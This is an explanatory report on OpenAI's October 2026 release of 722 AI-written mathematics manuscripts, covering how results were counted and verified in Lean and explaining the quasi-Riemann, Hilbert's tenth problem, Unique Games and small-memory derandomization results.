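# OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts

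## What OpenAI published and what led up to it

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. It put them in a public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store files and track changes to them. The company sorted the manuscripts into 372 result families, each about one open problem or a few closely related ones, in fields from number theory and geometry to theoretical computer science. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI's accompanying announcement, credits the results to an "internal frontier model". A month earlier the same model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years.

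Drawing on the repository, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that roughly one in eleven led to a published family. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, a program that works through a task without further instruction. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of "thinking" on ChatGPT Pro, a paid tier of the chatbot.

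### Open problems, proofs and formalizations

An open problem is a precise mathematical question that nobody has answered. Many open problems are conjectures, general statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not been able to prove. A proof is a chain of deductions that starts from accepted axioms and earlier theorems and ends at the statement, with every step following from what came before. A single wrong step can invalidate the whole proof and any later work that relies on it.

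Refuting a conjecture can take much less, because one case where it fails (a counterexample) is enough. Borsuk's conjecture, for instance, held that one can cut any bounded shape in n-dimensional space into n + 1 pieces, each of smaller diameter than the whole. Mathematicians have known since 1993 that this fails in very high dimensions. One of OpenAI's result families reports a counterexample in dimension nine.

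Another family reports a partial answer to the question of how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Seven colours are known to be enough. OpenAI's family reports that five are too few, which would leave six and seven as the only possible answers.

Mathematicians usually circulate a new proof as a preprint, a paper made public before a journal's referees have judged it. Refereeing a hard proof can take months or years, because the author skips steps that an expert can fill in, and the referee has to fill them in correctly. A computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean, but someone must first write out every step. Rewriting a statement and its proof in this way is called formalization. The writer marks any step that is still missing with the word "sorry". A Lean file that has no missing steps and that the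 computer accepts is called a Lean certificate.

A certificate rules out errors in the reasoning, but a person must still check that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. This takes far less work than refereeing. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a guide to an earlier OpenAI release, notes that its readers have twelve formal statements to compare, instead of 249 pages of ordinary proof to check.

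### From February to October 2026

OpenAI had been trying its models on research mathematics for most of the year. In February, it ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from specialists, and published the attempts (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It conceded then that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review.

On 20 May another internal model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 he had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like n^(1+δ), where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. For large n, this is more than the conjecture allows.

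On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company said that nobody had made progress on the main result for any of the ten problems it chose in at least a decade. One result gave new upper limits on how densely equal spheres can fill a high-dimensional space. Another answered a central question in group theory by establishing that not every group is sofic. A group is an algebraic description of symmetry, and a sofic group is one that finite permutations can approximate. An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, found the arguments. By OpenAI's estimate, the text the model generated in finding all ten cost roughly $2,000.

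People then prepared the manuscripts with the help of the same model, which afterwards formalized each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry", so all ten results had complete certificates. The August release later drew a dispute over credit, but its results were better verified than those in the October release, many of which have no certificate.

OpenAI began training the model behind the October manuscripts on 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and it set the new model to work on all the open ones, according to the company timeline quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute had posed the seven problems in 2000, with a prize of $1 million for each. A group of 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, according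 to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They reached a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them had started. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier and weaker model, needed another 17 hours to formalize and check the proof in Lean.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. The prize problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth forever. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September with the paper and the Lean files, concludes that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the smooth description breaks down, within a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on related problems, publicly questioned how OpenAI had come to take up the problem, and the dispute began the day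 the result was published.

Two weeks later, OpenAI reported success beyond Navier–Stokes. In a statement of 21 September, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it said the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. The statement also introduced an independent group of advisers. The group issued guidelines on 29 September, which OpenAI partly followed when it published the results a week later.

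The manuscripts are dated from these weeks. The paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about the limits of approximate computation, is dated 23 September. The paper on zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, is dated 30 September, and the one on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is dated 6 October, the day of the release. OpenAI therefore had some of the results for about two weeks before outsiders saw them, and others only briefly.

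TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that computing for the Navier–Stokes effort cost millions of dollars. By contrast, most of the October results needed one agent and a few hours each. This difference matters more than the number of papers for judging what the model can do, because a company can repeat a three-hour run thousands of times.

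### What the repository contains

The papers are in a folder named "preprints", with one subfolder per manuscript. A catalogue lists the result families by number and summarises each. A second folder holds the Lean files, with a page for each family that has a formalization. In the README file, a general introduction, OpenAI describes how it produced the results and warns that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that some results without a formalization "could have issues".

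OpenAI added ten reasoning summaries, which describe how the model reached a result. For the other families, it published the finished paper, and in many cases the Lean files, but no such summary. The company said it would add formalizations as it obtained them.

OpenAI expected to make corrections, so it keeps every earlier version of a paper public after a revision and records changes in a log, history.md. Each paper also has a ready-made citation for mathematicians who want to use the result. The servers where mathematicians normally post preprints routinely provide these features. OpenAI had to build its own because it chose GitHub, and it said it was still looking at alternatives that the mathematical community would host.

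Constantin notes two results that OpenAI did not obtain by its standard procedure. One is a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a restricted class of geometric objects called CM abelian varieties. The general conjecture is one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The other is the manuscript on the zeta function, which a person revised to make it easier to read. The figures for prompts and computing may therefore not hold for these two results, which are among the most prominent in the collection.

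### Results by outcome and by field

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) broke the families down in *On mass-produced math*, four days after the release. By their count, OpenAI reports full solutions for 63% of the families, or about 234. Another 27%, about 100 families, settle special cases, as the Hodge result does, answering the original question for only some of the objects it covers. The remaining tenth or so are in neither group.

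Leech and colleagues also counted 78 families, 21% of the total, whose result is a counterexample. These overlap with the other categories, because a counterexample to a conjecture answers the question completely. Nearly four in five families rest on something other than a counterexample, which counts against the idea that the AI succeeded mainly by trying very many cases until it found exceptions.

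The same analysis found a complete Lean certificate for 42% of the families, or about 156. In those families a computer has verified every step of the proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. For the remaining 58%, people must also check the reasoning.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the most exact figures for how the manuscripts are spread across fields. It lists 40 families with 73 papers in theoretical computer science, and 37 families with 50 papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements and networks. Together the two fields account for about a fifth of the families and a sixth of the manuscripts. The remaining 295 or so families are in other areas of mathematics, including number theory, algebraic geometry,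 group theory, topology, probability and logic.

The number of papers per family varies considerably. Family 102 contains the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and separate papers that establish related limits for particular problems, including Max-Cut, the problem of finding the best way to split a network in two. Many families in combinatorics consist of a single paper. Counting manuscripts therefore gives more weight to subjects in which the model wrote up consequences separately, so the number of families better indicates how many questions the release addresses.

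Families differ just as much in importance. Number 187 concerns Snaky, a game similar to noughts and crosses in which one player tries to occupy six squares in the shape of a snake. Snaky and the Unique Games Conjecture each count as one family in the total of 372.

### Why the published totals differ

News reports have given different totals for the release, often without explaining what they counted. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* gave 722 research papers, while Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) gave 372 results. Both figures are correct. A third total, 719, dates from 7 October, when OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

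| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 722 | manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October |
| 719 | manuscripts that remained after the three withdrawals |
| 372 | result families |
| "more than 350" | the same 372 families, in round numbers |
| "more than 100" | long-standing problems that OpenAI described as resolved on 21 September |
| about 4,000 | problems that OpenAI gave the model |

Some of the confusion comes from the word "problem". Retraction Watch and others write of 372 problems, which is roughly right, but 372 is the number of families, and a family may cover several related questions and may answer only part of one. The family numbers in the catalogue don't give the correct count either, because they have gaps and run to at least 376.

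These totals cover only the early October release, but OpenAI has published more since then. On 26 October, for example, it announced results from its models on the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it contains a line segment in every direction.

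## The number theory results: zeros of the zeta function and Hilbert's tenth problem

Two of the most prominent results in the release are in number theory. One restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, and so how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. The other concerns whether a computer program could decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The first result has a Lean certificate, and the second depends on two other manuscripts in the release.

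### The zeta function and the primes

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler found that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p. The two are equal because every whole number factors into primes in exactly one way. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and correspond to points in a plane. The extended function has a value everywhere except at s = 1, where it becomes infinite.

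The zeros are the points where ζ(s) = 0. Those at −2, −4, −6 and so on are called trivial because they are easy to find and have little effect on the primes. All the others lie in the critical strip, where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) defines the Riemann hypothesis as the conjecture that every zero in this strip has real part exactly 1/2. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that, for some fixed number less than 1, no zero has a larger real part.

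A formula of Riemann's connects the zeros to the primes. The number of primes up to x is close to a smooth estimate, roughly x divided by its natural logarithm, and the formula corrects this estimate with a term for each nontrivial zero. A zero with real part β contributes a term that grows like x^β, so the zeros with the largest real parts determine how large the error can be. One zero with real part 0.99 would produce errors of about x^0.99, even if all the others had real part 1/2.

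Showing that most zeros lie on the central line is therefore not enough. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude, the AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, raised the proven share of zeros on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Raising this share does not limit how far to the right the remaining zeros can lie.

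Mathematicians knew of a region without zeros of the zeta function next to the line where the real part is 1, but that region keeps narrowing as the imaginary part grows. Until October 2026, nobody could exclude zeros from a strip of fixed width.

### The quasi-Riemann theorem

OpenAI's manuscript of 30 September proves that the zeta function has no zero with real part above 7/8. The same boundary holds for every Dirichlet L-function. These functions resemble zeta, but each term has a weight that depends on the remainder when one divides n by a fixed number, the modulus. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the example of division by 4, where remainder 1 has weight +1, remainder 3 has weight −1 and even numbers have weight 0:

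L(s) = 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …

The zeta function describes how many primes there are up to x. The L-functions describe how those primes split among the possible remainders, for instance how many leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and how many leave remainder 3.

The theorem also excludes zeros near the left edge of the strip. Riemann showed that an equation relates ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s), which implies that if ρ is a nontrivial zero, so is 1 − ρ. A zero with real part 0.1 would require another with real part 0.9, which the theorem rules out. So no nontrivial zero has a real part below 1/8, and the theorem excludes zeros from a quarter of the critical strip in total. For a Dirichlet L-function, the zero at 1 − ρ may belong to a different L-function with related weights, but the theorem applies to all of them.

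OpenAI's theorem also rules out Siegel zeros. The older zero-free region for Dirichlet L-functions allowed a possible exception, a real zero within some constant divided by log q of 1, where q is the modulus. Nobody had found such a zero or managed to exclude one, so many theorems about primes had to allow for it. Lu, Zaman and Zhao (2026), in *Numerical Computations concerning Landau–Siegel Zeros*, had checked by computer that quadratic L-functions, the type that could have a Siegel zero, have no real zero at or above 1 − 1/(5 log q) for any modulus up to 10^10. At the top of that range, the check covers only real numbers from about 0.991 upwards. OpenAI's theorem excludes zeros above 0.875 for every modulus.

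For example, there are about 5.5 × 10^77 primes below x = 10^80. The theorem allows zeros with real part up to 7/8, so the error in the smooth estimate of this count is at most about x^(7/8), or 10^70 ignoring logarithmic factors, and roughly the first seven digits are correct. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the error is about x^(1/2), or 10^40, and roughly the first 37 digits are correct. For any fixed B below 1, the earlier bounds were weaker than x^B once x is large enough.

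For many purposes any fixed boundary is enough, even though the difference between 10^70 and 10^40 is enormous. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH", in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had proved these consequences only by assuming the Riemann hypothesis (RH). In the same article, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called the result "the most significant AI-for-math achievement so far, by quite a margin".

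Its practical value is small for now. Leech and colleagues note that it removes the need for random choices in some algorithms, such as the Miller–Rabin test for whether a number is prime, but the random versions are already fast. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any result in the release, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere.

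### How the proof works

The manuscript is 199 pages long. Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, gives a condensed version of its argument. The basic strategy goes back to J. E. Littlewood in the early twentieth century and uses the Möbius function μ(n). This is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. With these signs one can write the reciprocal of zeta as a sum:

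1/ζ(s) = 1 − 1/2^s − 1/3^s − 1/5^s + 1/6^s − …

Wherever zeta is zero, its reciprocal is infinite. If the plus and minus signs cancel well enough to keep the reciprocal finite throughout a region, zeta has no zeros there.

The proof works in a larger number system, Q(√−3), which consists of the numbers a + b√−3 where a and b are fractions. This system contains the cube roots of 1, so the proof can use special tools for cubes. It also has its own family of zeta-like functions, the Hecke L-functions. The zeros of zeta and of the Dirichlet L-functions are also zeros of this family, so a boundary for the family applies to them too.

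Let β* be the right-hand edge of the zeros of all the functions in the family. The argument is by contradiction. If β* were greater than 7/8, calculating one average in two ways would show that the reciprocals of all these functions remain finite slightly to the left of β*, which contradicts the definition of β*.

The average combines coefficients of the cubic theta function, a function with many symmetries. These coefficients are cubic Gauss sums, which encode which remainders are cubes after division by a given number. The first calculation uses the theta function's symmetries to bound the average directly from above. The second uses Poisson summation, a standard technique that replaces a sum over numbers with a sum over frequencies. This splits the average into a main term, which contains the reciprocal of an L-function, and many leftover terms. If the leftover terms are small, the upper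 bound must also hold for the main term, so the reciprocal stays finite further to the left than the assumption allows.

The proof uses the zeros themselves to control the leftover terms. A zero near the edge would force two auxiliary sums to be large at the same time, and estimates of the average size of powers of those sums limit how often this can happen.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the techniques in the release, describes how the theta function helps with the Möbius signs. Poisson summation produces Gauss sums for sixth powers. An identity of Helmut Hasse and Roger Heath-Brown absorbs the Möbius signs into cubic Gauss sums, which are the coefficients of the theta function. Its symmetry then turns the sixth-power problem into one about squares. For squares, mathematicians already had an efficient large sieve (an inequality that limits the average size of many sums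 at once), but the general version for cubes is too weak here.

The proof reaches 7/8 in two stages. The first gives the boundary 11/12. The second adds selected prime factors to the average, and a parameter ℓ measures their total size. Liu shows that the two calculations balance at

B = 11/12 − ℓ/4.

With ℓ = 0 this gives 11/12 again. Increasing ℓ moves the boundary to the left, but an extra error term appears above ℓ = 1/6. At ℓ = 1/6 the boundary is 11/12 − 1/24 = 7/8. The second stage needs the result of the first to control its error terms.

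Liu adjusted the parameters but could lower the boundary only to about 0.87496, and proved that this set of estimates cannot lower it further. Moving the boundary close to 1/2 would require substantially stronger estimates or a different method.

### How original the proof is

Specialists were surprised that the proof needed so little new theory. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had long expected a result of this kind to require new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described the proof as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of those ideas are tools that Dunn and Radziwiłł developed while working to settle the exact size of the sum of cubic Gauss sums over primes up to N. Heath-Brown had used a cubic large sieve to show that this sum can't be much larger than N^(5/6) (Quanta Magazine, 2022). In Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes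 to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn called the tools' appearance in OpenAI's proof "unexpected".

Leech and colleagues rate the originality low. They credit the manuscript with a new sieve, but note that OpenAI's text presents the main contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. *What the Machine Invented* rates the originality slightly higher. Its initial search found no earlier use of the cubic theta function's symmetries to bound sums of Möbius signs. It considers the improvement from 11/12 to 7/8 incremental and lists the main sieves among the tools the proof reuses. The two assessments are consistent if the novelty lies in where the proof applies the theta function.

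In a blog post, *A brief digest of some new OpenAI results*, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had expected a partial result as strong as this theorem before a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Most mathematicians had assumed that an idea strong enough to rule out zeros in any fixed strip would settle the whole hypothesis.

OpenAI also published a separate manuscript, dated 5 October, with a different argument for the weaker 11/12 boundary. Dunn believes this one is correct and was reviewing it with other mathematicians later that month. The Lean certificate covers the stronger result, the 7/8 boundary for zeta, Dirichlet and Hecke L-functions, but not the applications later in the paper.

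### The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In late October, Dunn thought it was too early to say whether OpenAI's method would help with the full Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude and that also covers every Dirichlet L-function. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* lists five theorems from the Lean files that together state the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to these functions.

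For zeta and the Dirichlet L-functions, this replaces 7/8 with 1/2, the best possible boundary. In the example above, the error at x = 10^80 falls from about 10^70 to about 10^40. The same improvement applies to counts of primes sorted by remainder. For example, the number of primes up to 10^80 that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 differs from half the estimated total by at most about 10^40.

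The argument differs considerably from OpenAI's. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) summarizes it and extends the method. Alpöge and Claude construct a determinant, a single number calculated from a grid of other numbers, and bound it from above and below. The main parts of the two bounds are equal and cancel, leaving an inequality in one direction for a sum over primes. An older theorem of Edmund Landau turns this inequality into a statement about zeros.

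Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper, because written versions were more than 250,000 pages long, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines.

On 21 November, the day after Alpöge's release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its main shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified only the result for zeta. That is probably why some reports describe the more general result as unsettled, but Rubinstein's separate computer checks passed for all five theorems, including those on Dirichlet L-functions.

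Calegari welcomed the proof but distinguished finding it from understanding it. Writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, he concluded, "Now the work on RH can begin." OpenAI's weaker theorem was easier to understand, since specialists could read its proof and recognise most of the methods within two weeks.

The October theorem still covers some functions that the November proof doesn't, because it applies to all the finite-order Hecke L-functions over Q(√−3), including many that are not built from Dirichlet L-functions. Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a series of increasingly general conjectures. The first three are the Riemann hypothesis, the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, and an extended hypothesis for larger number systems. The November proof settled the first two. Axiom Math's paper of 29 November settles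 part of the third, for number systems whose versions all consist of real numbers and for some closely related ones.

### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Any program that attempts the task will give a wrong answer or run forever on some equation.

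The same question for fractions (rational numbers) remained open. The equation y² = x³ − 2 has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5, and also solutions in fractions, such as x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. Other equations, such as 2x = 1, have solutions only in fractions. A program that tries every combination of fractions in turn will eventually find a solution if there is one, but if there is none, the search will never end. Procedures for deciding whether an equation has a solution in fractions exist for restricted classes, including all quadratic equations, and the 1970 result did not rule out one that works for every equation.

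The usual plan was to show that a procedure for fractions would also solve Hilbert's original problem, which no procedure can do. This would follow from a polynomial equation with a parameter t that has a solution in fractions exactly when t is a whole number. One could take any equation in whole numbers and attach a copy of that equation to each unknown, with the unknown in place of t. The combined system would have a solution in fractions exactly when the original equation had one in whole numbers.

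This plan stalled because nobody could find the test equation. Robinson had defined the whole numbers within the fractions in 1949, but her definition includes conditions of the form "for every number", and an equation can only express that some solution exists. The test equation may not exist at all, because a conjecture Barry Mazur made in the 1990s, about how an equation's rational solutions are spread among its real ones, would rule it out if true.

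OpenAI's 62-page proof gives a negative answer without defining the whole numbers inside the fractions, as Leech and colleagues explain. Such a definition would be enough, but an undecidability proof needs only a way to turn each whole-number equation into an equation in fractions that has a solution exactly when the original does. The translation can represent whole numbers indirectly, and a proof of this kind doesn't conflict with Mazur's conjecture.

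The argument relies on two other manuscripts from the release. One is *A pointwise 2-converse for elliptic curves with rational two-torsion*. Elliptic curves are equations such as y² = x³ − 2, and a central question about each is how many independent solutions it has in fractions. A converse theorem uses algebraic data about a curve to deduce properties of its L-function, which in favourable cases determines that number. The "2" in the title means that the data come from the prime 2.

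The other is *Fontaine–Mazur modularity at the prime 2*. Galois representations are algebraic objects that describe symmetries among the roots of equations, and the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture predicts which of them come from geometry. Modularity theorems connect such representations with modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions that mathematicians understand much better. The prime 2 is often the hardest case because many standard methods work only for odd primes.

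An error in either manuscript would leave the problem over the rationals open, even if all 62 pages were otherwise correct. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues listed both as unconfirmed. Checking the answer by hand therefore requires checking three papers, two of which concern elliptic curves and Galois representations, which many experts on undecidability do not work on.

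## The computer science results: unique games, small-memory computation and fast arithmetic

Most of theoretical computer science is about how many steps or how much memory a program needs to solve a solvable problem. The release's 40 families in the field include several of the best-known questions of this kind. Three of the results have Lean certificates: the Unique Games Conjecture, a theorem about randomness in programs with very little memory, and a faster way to multiply matrices.

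### Unique games

A unique game is a puzzle with variables, a fixed list of labels and constraints that each link two variables. It is called "unique" because once one variable in a constraint has a label, exactly one label for the other satisfies the constraint. The aim is to label all the variables so that as many constraints as possible hold.

For example, take three variables a, b and c and the labels 0, 1 and 2, with arithmetic that wraps round, so that 2 + 1 = 0. The constraints are

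b = a + 1, c = b + 1, c = a + 1.

If a = 0, the first constraint forces b = 1 and the second forces c = 2, but the third requires c = 1. The same conflict occurs when a = 1 or a = 2, because the first two constraints imply c = a + 2. The best labelling satisfies two of the three constraints.

An algorithm can easily check whether some labelling satisfies every constraint. It picks a label for one variable, uses the constraints to label every variable connected to it, and tries the next label if a conflict appears. This method fails when even a small fraction of the constraints must be violated, because nobody knows in advance which ones to ignore. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem then becomes extremely hard, even if a very poor approximation is acceptable.

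OpenAI's theorem confirms the conjecture. For all ε and δ above 0, there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ. For example, with ε = δ = 0.01, it is NP-hard to distinguish games that are at least 99% satisfiable from games that are at most 1% satisfiable. With k labels, a random labelling satisfies each constraint with probability 1/k, so k must be at least 1/δ, which is 100 when δ = 0.01.

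A problem is NP-hard if a fast program for it would give a fast program for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. OpenAI's proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. The input is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three simple statements to be true, and the problem is to decide whether all the conditions can be met at once. The proof gives a fast way to translate any such list into a unique game. If all the conditions can be met at once, the game is at least 1 − ε satisfiable. Otherwise, it is at most δ satisfiable.

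### What follows for Max-Cut and other problems

Max-Cut is the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best split is NP-hard, but in the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast algorithm that achieves, on average, at least about 0.878 of the maximum. It first uses an efficient technique called semidefinite programming to assign each point a direction in a high-dimensional space, so that linked points face away from each other as far as possible. A random plane through the centre then divides the directions into two groups.

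The Unique Games theorem implies that no fast program can guarantee even 880 for every such network, unless 3SAT also has a fast program. Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell had shown how to turn a unique game into a network, and *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) restates their construction. If there are R labels, each variable becomes 2^R points, one for every string of R bits, and each label corresponds to a position in the string. In the hardest case, after the constraints have matched up the labels, the links join strings that differ in about 84.5% of their positions.

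If a labelling satisfies nearly all the constraints, splitting the points by the bit in the position of the chosen label cuts about 84.5% of the links. If the game has no good labelling, essentially the best split is by whether most of a point's bits are 0 or 1, which cuts only about 74.2%. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 0.878, so a program that guaranteed a better ratio could tell the two kinds of game apart.

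Researchers had derived many other limits from Khot's Unique Games Conjecture in the same way, and for a wide range of problems these limits match what semidefinite programming achieves. This connection led OpenAI's model to the conjecture. According to *What the Machine Invented*, the prompt asked about the limits of the basic semidefinite method, and the model took up the conjecture as an intermediate goal.

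The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists separate hardness proofs in the same family for Max-Cut, Vertex Cover and two other problems, which start from older hardness results instead of the Unique Games theorem. The Vertex Cover problem is to choose as few points as possible so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. A simple method is to take any link with neither end chosen, choose both ends, and repeat until no such link remains. Every solution must contain at least one point from each of these pairs, so the method chooses at most twice as many points as necessary. OpenAI's manuscript reports that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two, such as 1.99, is NP-hard. For both Max-Cut and Vertex Cover, the direct proof gives the same limit as the Unique Games theorem.

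### The new code and its noise test

In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a weaker statement, in which the more satisfiable games are only guaranteed to be half satisfiable. The remaining difficulty was to increase that fraction from one half to nearly 1. Proofs in this area encode each label as a long string of bits, add random noise, and test the result. A correct encoding must nearly always pass the test, while a string that doesn't encode any label must usually fail. Weaker noise makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

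OpenAI's proof uses a new code in which the label is hidden inside a longer string x, and a function C recovers it. Adding a label k to the string changes the recovered label by exactly k:

C(x + k) = C(x) + k.

The proof also constructs noise, a random string a for which C(x + a) = C(x) with probability close to 1, so correct encodings survive it. But any sufficiently rich family of linear tests, which check whether the sum of some chosen bits is even or odd, detects the noise with probability at least 1/8. Both properties can hold because C is not linear. An incorrect encoding that passes must have a simple structure, and the theorem that Khot, Minzer and Safra had proved about such structures then applies unchanged.

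C is built by nesting blocks inside one another. The basic block maps three numbers (x₁, x₂, x₃) in a finite number system to their pairwise products, (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂). The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper very hard to read. In messages that Aaronson published, she described the code as "not the long code, not the short code", the two that specialists usually try. In 2018 Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer had proposed more complicated tests to close the same gap but could not combine them with the rest of a proof. OpenAI's argument keeps the simpler test and changes the noise.

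The proof also had to be consistent with an algorithm by Sanjeev Arora, Barak and Steurer that solves unique games much faster than exhaustive search, which had led some researchers to doubt the conjecture. OpenAI's proof translates a 3SAT list of size n into a game of size n^C, and *What the Machine Invented* notes that C is extraordinarily large, comparable to a tower of repeated powers. Running the algorithm on a game that large takes longer than solving the original list by brute force, so there is no contradiction.

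The Lean certificate covers the full theorem in 475 files. It also proves from scratch the main older results that the argument needs, including a version of the PCP theorem, the basis of most results about the hardness of approximation. No step depends on another OpenAI manuscript.

Minzer and two doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted a 95-page proof of a related result on 14 September, three weeks before the release and three days after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). The proof concerns 4-to-1 games, in which up to four labels of one variable can fit the same label of the other. Unlike unique games, these games can remain hard even when some labelling satisfies every constraint. The result implies that colouring a network with any fixed number of colours is NP-hard, even if three colours would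 be enough. OpenAI's release includes the stronger version for 2-to-1 games.

### Randomness and small memory

Complexity theorists measure memory as well as time. A program with logarithmic memory can reread its input any number of times, but for an input of n bits, its working memory is limited to a fixed multiple of log n bits. For an input of about a million bits, log n is about 20, so the working memory can hold a few counters and positions in the input but is far too small to hold a copy of it.

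The class L contains the problems that a program can solve with logarithmic memory and no randomness. BPL contains those it can solve if it may also flip coins and give a wrong answer with small probability, and RL allows errors in one direction only. OpenAI's theorem is that L = RL = BPL, so a program with logarithmic memory can solve the same problems without coin flips as with them.

Checking whether two points in a network are connected shows why this is not obvious. A program can move through the network at random, storing only its current position and the number of steps so far. If there is a route, the program will very probably find it in a reasonable time. A systematic search normally keeps a list of the points it has visited, and the list doesn't fit in the memory. In 2005 Omer Reingold found a systematic search that does fit, but it works only for this problem and others that reduce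 to it.

A program with c log n bits of memory has about n^c possible states. Its random run is a walk on a network of these states, and the deterministic program has to estimate the probability that the walk ends in "yes" without storing a table of the network. The obvious recursive method needs about (log n)² bits. William Hoza proved the best earlier general bound, (log n)^(3/2)/√(log log n), in 2021, and *SC Derandomization for Regular ROBPs and Models Beyond BPL* (2026) cites it as the record. For n = 2^20, ignoring constants, the recursive method needs 400 bits, Hoza's needs about 43, and the theorem reduces this to 20.

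Many earlier attempts used pseudorandom generators, which stretch a few random bits into many that look random to the program. OpenAI's proof instead reshapes the network of states in about log n stages. Each stage reduces the largest transition probabilities by a fixed factor and at most doubles the number of states in use, while corrections keep the final answer the same. Once every transition probability is small, sampling gives a reliable estimate, and all the samples can share the same roughly log n random bits. These bits have only about n^c possible settings, for some constant c, so a deterministic program can try them all and average the results.

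Nested calculations would still use too much memory if each needed its own space. The proof avoids this partly with a technique from catalytic computation, in which a program uses memory that already holds other data, then restores that data.

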